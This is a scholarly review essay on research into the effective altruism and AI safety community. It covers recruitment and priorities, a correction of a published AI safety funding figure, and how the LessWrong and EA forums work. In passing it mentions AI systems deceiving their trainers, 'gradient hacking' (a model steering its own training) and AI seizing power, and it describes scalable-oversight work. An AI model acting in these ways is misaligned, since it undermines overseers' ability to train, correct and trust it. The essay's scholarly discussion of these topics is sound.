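These texts show that some influential people wanted the public message to differ from their own priorities, but not that everyone who wrote about poverty did. Close reading of selected passages can establish that a view existed, but a count is needed to show how common it was. The core version also wasn't secret. 80,000 Hours had put AI at or near the top of its public list of problems since 2016, and Gleiberman herself says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". Some leaders really had changed their minds, including Holden Karnofsky. Taillandier and colleagues describe his early doubts about funding work on AI risk.

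Gleiberman anticipates part of this objection. She accepts that members disagree, that some of the most involved still put poverty first, and that those who turned to AI did so sincerely. But she claims that the priorities of a small group of founders and funders keep prevailing because these people run the main organisations and control the money. This could be true however much other members debate.

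### The link to transhumanism

Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), a working paper subtitled "Doing transhumanism better", goes further and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". It came out in the same month as the first paper, as a draft chapter of a longer study. The first paper was peer-reviewed, while this one appeared in a series that aims to publish findings quickly, even if they are unfinished.

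Gleiberman's history begins with the Extropians, American transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s who were mostly libertarian and often hostile to government. By the late 1990s, Bostrom and others wanted universities and policymakers to take transhumanism seriously, and the Extropians' politics made that harder. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. After that, by her account, transhumanists increasingly presented their aims as a way of saving lives. Some promised that superintelligence would cure disease and end poverty. Others, more effectively in her view, focused on preventing disasters that such technologies might cause.

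Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" connects the two approaches. It considers how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. By his estimate, colonising our local supercluster one second sooner would add more than 10²⁹ lives. This gives utilitarians a reason to develop technology as fast as possible, but a stronger reason to prevent extinction, which would lose all of that future rather than the small part lost through delay. Someone who wants to maximise the expected number of good lives should therefore put preventing extinction first and then build the technology safely. Gleiberman argues that this reasoning keeps the original goal of developing the technology. She quotes a 2018 footnote in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being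 wiped out by it.

Gleiberman documents the connections between people well. Toby Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2004 and worked at his institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Nick Beckstead, who helped found CEA, was writing a doctoral thesis on the far future while he told reporters about donations to poor people abroad. A researcher at Bostrom's institute told Taillandier that the ambition to reshape the distant future made effective altruism a continuation of transhumanism "in a much wider sense". This remark is weaker evidence for Gleiberman's argument than it might be, because Taillandier had set out to interview transhumanists and had commented on a draft of Gleiberman's working paper.

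"Trojan horse" implies an intent to deceive, which shared intellectual origins can't establish. Two generations of a movement may want the same technologies for different reasons, or the younger one may have kept the older one's fears but lost interest in its hopes. The term is a poor fit for a member who has never wanted to colonise space and mainly wants AI companies to stop. It fits someone who holds Soares's view much better, though he stated that view openly.

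### What would a newcomer have been told?

Taillandier and colleagues describe a movement that argues openly about its priorities, whereas Gleiberman says a few leaders set those priorities early and revealed them gradually. If both accounts are to be tested, they should predict different experiences for someone who went to a first meeting in, say, 2014.

If Gleiberman is right, a newcomer would first have heard about malaria nets and Peter Singer's drowning child, a thought experiment that compares refusing to help the distant poor to refusing to pull a child out of a pond. AI would have come up much later, and experienced members would mostly have agreed about it already. On Taillandier's account, the newcomer should have heard people disagree from early on about which cause mattered most and admit that their numbers were uncertain. The newcomer might have learned later that the leaders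 cared more about AI than ordinary members did, but would have had no reason to feel tricked.

Some members did feel tricked, or at least uneasy. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, saw introductory materials that were mostly about global poverty and featured AI much less prominently. When he went to a conference in Oxford to find out what the core of the movement thought, he found that most of them considered the far future more important. He agreed, but wrote that the arrangement felt, "with some exaggeration", like a conspiracy or a church. Sam Hilton, who had organised groups, reported in 2020 that people worried about a bait-and-switch. Another member said he took several years to accept longtermism and had never felt deceived. All of these accounts come from Gleiberman's collection and were written by people still interested enough to post, so they may leave out the newcomers who felt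 most deceived and left.

The dates explain some of the conflict between the two accounts. Gleiberman places the broad, poverty-focused outreach mainly between 2013 and 2016, and says that leaders endorsed AI safety more openly from about 2016 or 2017 and that members then began to object. Taillandier's interviews started in 2016, so they may have found open disagreement because members were learning of priorities that, according to Gleiberman, they hadn't heard about before. In 2019 a guide for local groups still suggested starting with poverty or animals, but warned organisers to mention the less familiar causes too, in case newcomers later felt misled.

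The same test would be harder to run on today's recruits. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a student feature on a revived club at the University of Pennsylvania, says in its subtitle that the members want to rescue humanity from AI. A student who reads this before the first meeting is unlikely to be surprised when AI comes up at the third.

In February 2023 a member of the community went to Berkeley to find out what people there found hard to say. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually with about 30, and posted short anonymous stories online about the experiences of about ten, with each person's consent. One man, called Aaron in the stories, had run a local effective altruism group before he moved into AI alignment. The Centre for Effective Altruism had sent him discussion templates with the conclusions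 already filled in. He took this to mean that he should hold conversations that seemed open but steer them to those conclusions, which he came to regret.

A newcomer to Aaron's group would have heard free discussion, as Taillandier's account predicts, and ended up with the beliefs that Gleiberman's account predicts. In an interview, the newcomer might honestly have said that everything was up for debate. The templates alone wouldn't show how organisers used them, since a cautious organiser might have treated a filled-in conclusion as one example. A researcher would have to observe the discussions to find out. Aaron's story is a single case, and he no longer endorsed it by the time it appeared.

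### What members don't say in public

The other Berkeley stories are mostly about people keeping things to themselves. A young researcher avoids asking basic questions because he came to find mentors and fears they will dismiss him. Another man works out his ideas through free association and metaphor, then adds citations and a more orderly argument before posting them on LessWrong, because he thinks readers would otherwise ignore them. A third suspects that a friend's job at an AI company could contribute to the end of civilisation, but finds it too awkward to say so. A member of the effective altruism movement can't think clearly about whether it does more harm than good, because most of his friends and colleagues belong to it and he fears they would drift away if he left.

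These accounts show that Gleiberman's method misses doubts that people were unwilling to publish. The man who edits his posts, for example, appears in them to reason in the approved style, and a scholar who reads them later cannot see his first drafts. Gleiberman was still right that the forums contain remarkably candid criticism, which supplied much of her best evidence.

One story bears on Gleiberman's thesis about transhumanism. A man called William says that people in Berkeley seem to agree on a transhumanist future once humanity has dealt with existential risk. He dislikes this idea and thinks it influences people's beliefs and decisions. He keeps fairly quiet, partly because he has no alternative to offer and partly because he fears starting a quarrel that would distract everyone from more urgent dangers. If he is right about his colleagues, Gleiberman is right about some of the group's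 assumptions. But William is a member who doesn't share them, and a forum search or a list of the movement's stated goals would not have revealed his disagreement.

The stories also complicate what Taillandier's interviewees said about their motives. A man called Richard finds it hard to know whether to believe people when they explain their career decisions, because they give him arguments about the problem itself and seem to play down the social reasons. Population ethics may have been the graduate student's whole reason, as he said, or he may also have liked the people he met or needed a supervisor. Interviewers hear the reasons people remember and consider respectable. To check them, a researcher could follow students for a few years and see whether those with the same moral views but fewer friends in the field made the same choice.

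The visitor's questions partly determined what these interviews found. For example, the visitor asked people to describe a time when they had difficulty voicing an opinion, and which topics were hard to think about because of social pressure. Even a contented member of a healthy group can answer such questions. The visitor also chose some stories because they were surprising, and said it was uncertain how representative they were.

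However, the visitor let the interviewees correct the drafts and then say whether they still agreed with them. Most did, but within months several held their views less strongly. One man had overheard two influential people discussing how to gain status by looking more useful than they were. He later said that he didn't consider the incident typical of Berkeley. Few academic interview studies report whether the people quoted have changed their minds, which would be useful to know about a community whose members pride themselves on doing so.

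### Access and the researcher's position

Members probably told this visitor things they would not have told a stranger. The visitor knew the vocabulary and didn't need alignment explained, and the interviewees could expect a sympathetic reading. The same closeness may have kept the visitor from asking about things everyone there took for granted.

Outsiders can get candid answers too. Taillandier's interviewees spoke of magic numbers and a possible cult, and some of the harshest comments in the joint paper come from people in cultured meat who dealt with effective altruists but didn't belong to the movement. One scientist disliked the movement's dogmatic thinking and lack of humility, although he was glad of the money it had brought in. This suggests that Gleiberman was too pessimistic about interviews, though she may have been right about official spokespeople. When she asked CEA to confirm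 that it had bought a manor house near Oxford, it asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying, so she got the title deeds from the land registry.

Her position affected her conclusions as well as her access. She came from a university institute for development policy, where people care about whether aid reaches the poor, so she was well placed to notice that a movement known for funding malaria nets was spending money on its own members. She might have been less alert to the possibility that someone could move from malaria to AI for good reasons. She describes movement down the funnel as indoctrination, but her texts show only that people changed their minds in a consistent direction after meeting persuasive people and reading their arguments, as students also do during a physics degree.

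Ethnographers try to get past some of these problems by staying longer. In an unpublished dissertation, *Radical consequence and heretical knots*, Artus (2018) studied effective altruists in London by going to their events and interviewing them about how they used data to decide what to do. His findings contradict the popular idea that they ignore emotion. A woman he calls Claire tried to reduce the role of emotion in her decisions, while others deliberately watched films of factory farms to motivate themselves. One person described giving to a local charity as a guilty pleasure, like buying an ice cream. In Artus's view, these people did care about distant strangers, but they often worked out whom to help before feeling for them.

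He also saw that they relied heavily on charity evaluators. Claire told him that these organisations had done more research than she ever could. Deferring to an evaluator is reasonable when it can point to a trial, but riskier when its advice depends on a guess about the far future. The dissertation is about giving and ethics, however, and London donors in 2018 may have had little in common with AI researchers in Berkeley. Sarah, a volunteer he followed, left the group because she couldn't see herself as the kind of person it wanted her to become. Neither Taillandier nor Gleiberman set out to study people who left.

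Milan Griffes (2019), who had earlier asked for an ethnography of effective altruism, posted a link to Artus's study on the EA Forum. One reader got little out of the first chapter and asked for a summary of the main points. Another wasn't sure how much of the London community Artus had captured, but recognised Sarah's reason for leaving. Members can correct an ethnographer's facts and say which interpretations seem right to them, though they may accept a flattering interpretation more readily than an accurate one.

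Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale, does fieldwork among people who build AI systems. His project summary, *Encoding the Future*, dates from April 2024, when the Wenner-Gren Foundation approved his grant. He planned to observe AI researchers in the Bay Area at work and outside it, conduct interviews and analyse media. He wanted to know how believing in either of two futures that circulate there, one in which AI makes humanity flourish and one in which it destroys civilisation, affects people's lives and work.

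Spencer Kaplan's research question seems to have changed once he was in the field. According to the NYU Institute for Public Knowledge's profile *Spencer Kaplan*, his dissertation now starts from researchers who build some of the most capable AI systems and often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. He examines how these researchers use techniques from the human sciences and the management of workers to study and deploy the systems. The earlier publications the profile cites are on subjects such as blockchain and finance. Some of the machine-learning researchers and developers he studies may have no connection with effective altruism, so his work could provide the comparison that most studies of the AI safety community lack.

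Kaplan once worked at an AI startup, which should help him understand what he sees. He had already called the technology "harmful" in his grant summary, so he began the fieldwork with a view on a question his subjects argue about. That needn't spoil the work, because he can learn how people live with a belief without deciding whether it is true, and readers who know his view can watch for places where it might have influenced him.

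Sarah Paust's doctoral project at UCLA comes closest to addressing the question about newcomers. The UCLA Bedari Kindness Institute describes a plan to study how people in the United States and the Netherlands become effective altruists, using ideas from the anthropology of philanthropy, morality and religious conversion. Gleiberman found members using the word "convert" for their own recruitment, though "conversion" may sound like a judgement. The comparison with religion gives Paust a reason to ask about doubts, friendships and the order in which people adopted their beliefs, which a survey of current views would miss. It could also mislead if it makes every change of mind look like a profession of faith. An ethnographer who attended introductory meetings in both countries could record what organisers say about AI and when they say it. To learn what organisers said in 2014, she would have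 to rely on old slides and the memories of people who stayed or left.

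## What do maps of the funding show?

Gleiberman argues that a small group keeps setting effective altruism's priorities partly because it controls the money. Anyone can check the claim about money without interviews, because several of the main funders publish their grants. A funding map compiles those grants to show who paid whom and when.

Mapping AI safety funding means collecting the public grant records, deciding which grants count as AI safety, assigning each to a recipient and a year, and adding up the amounts. The first three steps involve choices that can change the result severalfold.

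Stephen McAleese mapped the funding in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025. He wanted to help people find money for their research, not to study the community. He counts research that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. He also concentrates on funders connected with effective altruism and on the leading AI companies. His map is therefore a good guide to who funds the AI safety community, but citing it as proof that effective altruists fund most AI safety research would be circular.

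### Where the choices matter

Funders label grants for their own purposes, which may differ from those of someone mapping the funding. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* takes every grant that Open Philanthropy had labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", excludes those for policy, and sorts the rest by topic, usually from the grant's name alone. It counts $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, but was written before the year ended. This method misses relevant grants with other labels. For example, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2.4 million for a programme that trains AI safety researchers, under the label "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

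The foundation's own figure for 2024 is six times as large. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Both figures could be correct, since they measure different things.

A fall in total funding can also have causes other than a funder's loss of interest. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* reports that Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding those for evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. Responding to a similar complaint, Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, said that the foundation had too few people to assess projects and had struggled to hire more. He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing,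 they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

Some funders give money to other funders, so a map of the funding can count the same money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023), which mostly makes small grants, got about 45% of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy. Counting this money both when Open Philanthropy gives it and when the fund passes it on overstates the field's total funding. McAleese avoids this by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund from Open Philanthropy's total. This makes the overall sum correct, but it slightly understates Open Philanthropy's importance and makes the fund look more independent than it is. Duplicate records can also cause double counting. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists grants on its website that Open Philanthropy recommended, so combining its list with Open Philanthropy's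 would count some grants twice.

Large grants often cover several years, so it matters how a chart dates them. In 2021 Open Philanthropy approved about $12 million over five years for a research centre at Berkeley. McAleese's chart puts the whole sum in 2021, though the centre would have had about $2.4 million a year to spend. This is one reason the foundation's giving seems to rise and fall sharply from year to year.

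Maps of the funding can omit very large gifts. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. That is about twice the $336 million that McAleese counts from Open Philanthropy for AI safety since 2017, but he leaves it off his chart. Including it would make the 2021 total much larger than those of the surrounding years, whether or not the institute spent the money that year. Funders also make grants they don't publish. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026, estimates Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants from the funder's public lists and notes that the unpublished amount is unknown.

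AI companies' internal budgets are the hardest to estimate. McAleese guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied it by a typical salary and roughly doubled the result to cover costs such as offices and computing. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together, he estimated $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low because companies spend so much on computing. The estimate is also out of date, since he assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees.

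### Totals by funder and year

McAleese collected earlier estimates of spending on AI safety, which were about $9 million in 2017 and, for effective altruists alone, about $40 million in 2019. The table gives later figures in millions of US dollars. The figures for 2022 and 2023 are from McAleese, and those for Coefficient Giving from 2024 onwards are from Coefficient Giving itself. The other figures for 2025 and 2026 are from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses. A dash means these sources give no comparable figure.

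| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | – | 46 | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 30 | – | 35 | 30 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | – | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | – | – | – | 30 | 100 |
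| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | – | 10 | 20 |

McAleese used a different definition for the 2023 count, so the first row does not show that Open Philanthropy more than tripled its giving in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own figures are safer to compare with one another. By those figures, giving doubled in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant, $160 million to Geoffrey Irving's new alignment research organisation, Resolution, nearly equals the foundation's commitments for all of 2024.

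The second row also depends on how someone sorted the grants by cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, supports several causes. For *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum member looked briefly at the websites of the 89 organisations the fund had recommended for grants and assigned each to one or two causes. The total for AI was $34 million, close to the digest's figure.

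The FTX Future Fund appears only once because it lasted nine months. In its first public update, the Future Fund (2022) said its main aim for the year was to test new ways to give money away. It took open applications and let selected people make grants with its money. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly $1 billion, and it granted around $100 million.

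About a third of that went to AI safety. McAleese counts $20 million from February to June and $32 million by August. He leaves out later donations because recipients had to return many of them during the bankruptcy, and he warns that even $32 million may be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants it announced. Open Philanthropy gave about twice as much that year to technical research other than evaluations. So the fund where Ahmed and her colleagues began their search for the community was a large new source of money, but not the main one.

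By the digest's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million of the roughly $550 million in philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, or nearly three-quarters. (The foundation's own total is lower because the digest counts from different lists.) In 2026 the foundation would supply $1 billion of roughly $1.8 billion, or about 56%. Its share would fall even as its giving more than doubled, because Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give so much.

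This fall in share is uncertain. Some money appears under more than one funder, and the digest estimated Longview's figure by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. The digest also counts part of the programme of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. That part includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and McAleese would exclude some of this work. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be about 65%.

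### Adding governments and companies

The largest funder's share depends even more on which other funders are counted. McAleese's figures for 2023 are old, but they cover enough kinds of spending to show this. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave $80 million, of which $46 million, or 57%, came from Open Philanthropy.

McAleese's other sources come to about $65 million, made up of $32 million for companies' safety teams, two grant programmes of $10 million each from AI companies, $11 million of academic funding, and the rest from small donors. Including these lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 32%. In April 2023 the UK government also announced £100 million, about $127 million, for a taskforce on AI. The share falls to 17% if all of that counts towards 2023, or to about 25% if it is spread over three years.

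| What the total includes, 2023 | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Three philanthropic funds | $80 million | 57% |
| Also companies, universities and small donors | $145 million | 32% |
| Also the UK taskforce, counted in full | $272 million | 17% |

Even these totals are uncertain. McAleese estimates that academic research, excluding the American government's programme, receives about $1 million a year, but his upper bound is $64 million. The figure depends on how much research on subjects such as the robustness of AI systems he counts as AI safety, even though the researchers may never have thought about existential risk. At the upper bound, universities would have spent more on AI safety than Open Philanthropy did.

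The right total depends on the question. Someone studying what keeps independent research groups alive can ignore OpenAI's payroll, because those groups can't apply for that money. But someone who wants to know who pays for AI safety research has to include companies and universities, whose share could be large. An up-to-date map would also need figures for the government AI safety institutes that several countries have since created. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations, compares their funding and work.

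### Checking the $211 million figure

Taillandier and colleagues, citing Open Philanthropy's website, report that it directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023, including $211 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. If these figures are right, one university centre received about 78% of the money.

The figure looks doubtful even without the grant records. The same passage lists $30 million for OpenAI, which was then a non-profit, and $14 million for MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. After subtracting these and the $211 million, about $15 million is left for everyone else over eight years. Yet five grants from 2023 that McAleese gives as examples add up to $14 million.

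Three grants totalling $17.7 million went directly to UC Berkeley for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They are listed in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organisation that hires staff and buys equipment for it. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* records the first of these grants. Three later grants paid for machine-learning researchers and other support, a computing cluster, and interns. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records the grant for interns. A map that sorts grants only by the recipient's name would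 leave all four out of CHAI's total.

| Award | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 |
| July 2017 | BERI, for work with CHAI | $403,890 |
| After January 2019 | BERI, for researchers and support | $705,000 |
| After November 2019 | BERI, for computing | $1,126,160 |
| After February 2022 | BERI, for interns | $500,000 |
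| Total | | $20,445,846 |

The total is about a tenth of the published figure, though it omits a January 2019 grant to BERI that a later record mentions without an amount. A copy of the funder's record in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* puts the grant for interns at $1,050,000 after a revision in May 2025, which would raise the total to $21.0 million. Someone may have misplaced a decimal point and turned $21.1 million into $211 million. That is a guess, but missing grants are a much less likely explanation, because they would have to add up to about $190 million.

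The $270 million total looks reasonable, since McAleese counts $336 million from the same funder over a slightly different period. If the total is right, CHAI received about 8% of the money instead of 78%, and the combined share of CHAI, OpenAI and MIRI falls from 94% to 24%. Open Philanthropy must then have spread most of its money over many other recipients.

This correction weakens Taillandier and colleagues' claim that the figures show Open Philanthropy wanted to develop academic subjects relevant to AI safety. Its support for CHAI still shows that, but $20 million is a much smaller commitment to one centre than $211 million. The correction does not change how much the field depended on Open Philanthropy, because all the money in the calculation came from that funder.

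### Private money and public selection

Even an accurate map can give the wrong idea of who chose the recipients. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures started a joint programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, to fund research on making machine-learning systems safe. The programme offered $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to support it. Adding this grant to the programme's budget would count it twice and give a total of $25 million.

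Under the rules in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF ran the peer review and decided who got the money. The private funders could observe the process and read the proposals and unsigned reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts.

The private funders could have influenced the programme earlier, when the partners decided what to ask for. The call for proposals describes the partners' goals as joint. It asks for rigorous evidence of safety and excludes projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also mentions some of the AI safety community's concerns, such as reverse-engineering a model's internal logic and systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. But a government agency could have chosen these subjects by itself, and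 the call doesn't identify who proposed them.

The recipients of the first awards were quite unlike the community's usual ones. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 university projects, several of them about self-driving cars, robots or power grids. A Harvard project seeks mathematical assurances about generative AI in the near and long term. Another, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aims among other things to prevent bias and discrimination, which McAleese's definition of AI safety leaves out. A map can correctly credit Open Philanthropy with a quarter of the programme's funding, but this does not mean that the foundation chose a quarter of the projects.

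Coefficient Giving's own process is much faster. In 2026 it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation moves quickly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which would make six months a long wait. But two colleagues with similar assumptions may overlook a problem that an outside reviewer would notice.

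### Dependence and what might have happened otherwise

Funding maps are good at showing concentration and dependence. The average AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy in McAleese's data was $1.67 million, but the median was about $257,000, so a minority of large grants accounted for much of the money. The Long-Term Future Fund was worried about its reliance on Open Philanthropy and tried to reduce it. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy agreed to give two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

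A large funder may itself depend on a few people. In its annual letter for 2025, Coefficient Giving says over $200 million of the money it directed came from donors other than Good Ventures. Since it gave about $1 billion in all, roughly four-fifths came from Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. These figures cover every cause Coefficient Giving supports, so the proportion for AI safety may differ.

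Maps of the funding cannot show what recipients would have done without the money. If a graduate student at CHAI had lost a stipend from Open Philanthropy, the student might have left AI safety, done the same research on a government fellowship, or joined a company's safety team. The funder's influence would be different in each case, even though the grant record would be identical.

A map may also give the largest funder too much credit. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* points out that Open Philanthropy can easily miss small, new organisations. It suggests that smaller donors find them first and then pass them on to Open Philanthropy, which can fund their growth. If that happens, Open Philanthropy will account for most of an organisation's income even though a smaller donor took the initial risk.

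The Long-Term Future Fund gives a rare indication of which grants depended on plentiful money. When less money became available at the end of 2022, the fund raised its standard for approving applications. It estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The recipients of those grants would probably not have got money from the fund a few months later, but some might have found it elsewhere.

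Published grant records include only successful applicants, so researchers can't use them to compare people who were funded with people who were turned down. The Long-Term Future Fund gives applications numerical ratings. A researcher with access to those ratings could compare applicants who just passed with those who just failed, and see how many in each group were still working on AI safety two years later.

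## How do forums and a shared vocabulary hold the community together?

Many people who argue about the dangers of AI have never applied for a grant, so a map of the funding omits them. They can still take part on three websites. LessWrong covers reasoning and AI, the AI Alignment Forum covers research on aligning powerful AI systems, and the EA Forum covers every cause effective altruists support. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, runs the first two, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum.

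### Who may post, and what people read

Anyone may write for LessWrong about almost anything, but moderators review a newcomer's first post or comment and can reject it. According to LessWrong's guide for users, they also decide where each accepted post belongs. "Frontpage" posts, which appear on the home page by default, should be broadly relevant, of lasting interest, and written to explain, not to persuade. Other posts remain public, but readers must change a setting or look elsewhere on the site to find them. An essay on how an AI system might deceive its trainers can easily meet the Frontpage criteria, but an appeal to support this month's AI bill probably can't.

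Votes determine how long a post stays prominent. Each post has a score, called karma, which rises with upvotes and falls with downvotes. Users also earn karma from everything they write, and those with more of it cast heavier votes. The EA Forum works in much the same way, and its *Vote strength* lists the weights. An ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a "strong" vote, which is worth one point from a beginner, six from someone with 1,000 karma and nine from someone with 10,000, enough to cancel the strong votes of nine beginners.

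Members disagree about whether weighting votes by karma is healthy. *Revisiting the karma system* raises the concern that relatively few people could influence which discussions others see. In a poll titled *Vote power should scale with karma*, one member complained that a couple of heavy votes can bury a reasonable comment in a thread about animal welfare. Another replied that karma is a helpful measure of how useful a writer has been, and that most posts with negative scores deserved them. But someone who shares the majority's taste would think those scores were deserved even if the system were suppressing good dissent. The forum's staff could learn more by recounting old votes with equal weights to see how much the front page would have changed.

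Staff also choose some of what people read. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week and email them to more than 30,000 subscribers, over half of whom typically open the message. EA Forum's *New start here* advises newcomers to begin with a weekly email of selected posts. The EA Forum also ranks posts about the community itself lower by default, according to its *Follow and filter topics*.

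The Alignment Forum is much more selective. In 2021 it had 50 to 100 members who could post without review, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. Working professionally on alignment wasn't enough to join, because several existing members usually had to be excited about a person's work first. Anyone else could submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope a member would promote it to the Alignment Forum. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where the public can discuss it. The administrators hoped that immediate publication and voting would serve some of the functions of journals.

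These rules kept out some people the forum presumably wanted. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student who studied how AI models work internally describes applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. The student had co-written a post on the forum but couldn't answer comments on it. A co-author who was already a member asked a moderator they knew about the student's application, and the moderator suggested posting on LessWrong instead. Someone from the forum later explained that staff don't reply to applications and look at them only when they next invite people. In August 2021 the forum made it easier for non-members to submit work.

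Moderators now have much more to read. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. A policy from that year barred first-time writers from using any such text but let established users use AI as an assistant if they added significant value. In the comments on LessWrong's announcement, one user said they relied on the chatbot Claude to turn their thoughts into "normal speak". A comment they wrote with its help had 13 upvotes, and one they wrote alone in the same discussion had 1. The two comments may have differed in other ways, but style probably affects whose views get attention.

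### From a forum post to a published paper

Some ideas spread well beyond the forums. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote an Alignment Forum post about how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, a problem that seemed too early to study. She suggested testing methods of supervision on subjects where a model knows more than one group of people but less than another. For example, a model may know more about medicine than most patients but less than a doctor. Patients could use the method being tested to try to get good advice from the model, and a doctor could then grade the advice. This approach is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

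In November 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which reported an experiment based on the proposal. People who could consult an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided. By 2025 the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini had explained sandwiching in *What Is AI Safety?*, citing both the post and the experiment. Bowman already took part in the forums, having posted a guide to AI safety and neighbouring communities on LessWrong two months before his paper came out.

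Other posts have stayed in use for longer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a LessWrong post from October 2019 on "gradient hacking", the idea that a model might deliberately influence how training changes it. Its reference list also includes a short, informal forum entry from April 2026, the month before the paper appeared, and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum.

Tracing an idea into policy is harder. In a fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure quotes Matt Clifford, who helped organise the British government's 2023 AI summit. Clifford said that when he visited China, people wanted to discuss almost the same list of risks that he would expect in a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum, but he didn't know how much of this was causal. One of the terms he heard was "CBRN", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which defence planners used long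 before chatbots became a concern. To show that a forum influenced a policy document, a researcher would need drafts or correspondence showing where its wording came from.

### What the shorthand leaves out

Sandwiching has a fairly precise meaning, but several of the community's commonest terms are looser.

Researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it does what people want or intend. The term lets them discuss a chatbot that flatters its users and a future system that seizes power as versions of one problem, but it leaves open whose wishes the system should follow and what counts as a wish. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that people's goals, preferences, values and interests can conflict, and that there is no simple way to combine the preferences of many people. Disadvantaged people may also learn to want less than would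 be good for them, so satisfying their preferences could leave them badly off. The paper adds that "misalignment" can be a euphemism when a biased program deprives someone of a job.

They are just as critical of other labels in the debate. "Long term" makes the people who use it sound farsighted, though the harms they fear may come within a decade. "Ethics" is a misleading name for the opposing camp, because longtermism is itself a moral view.

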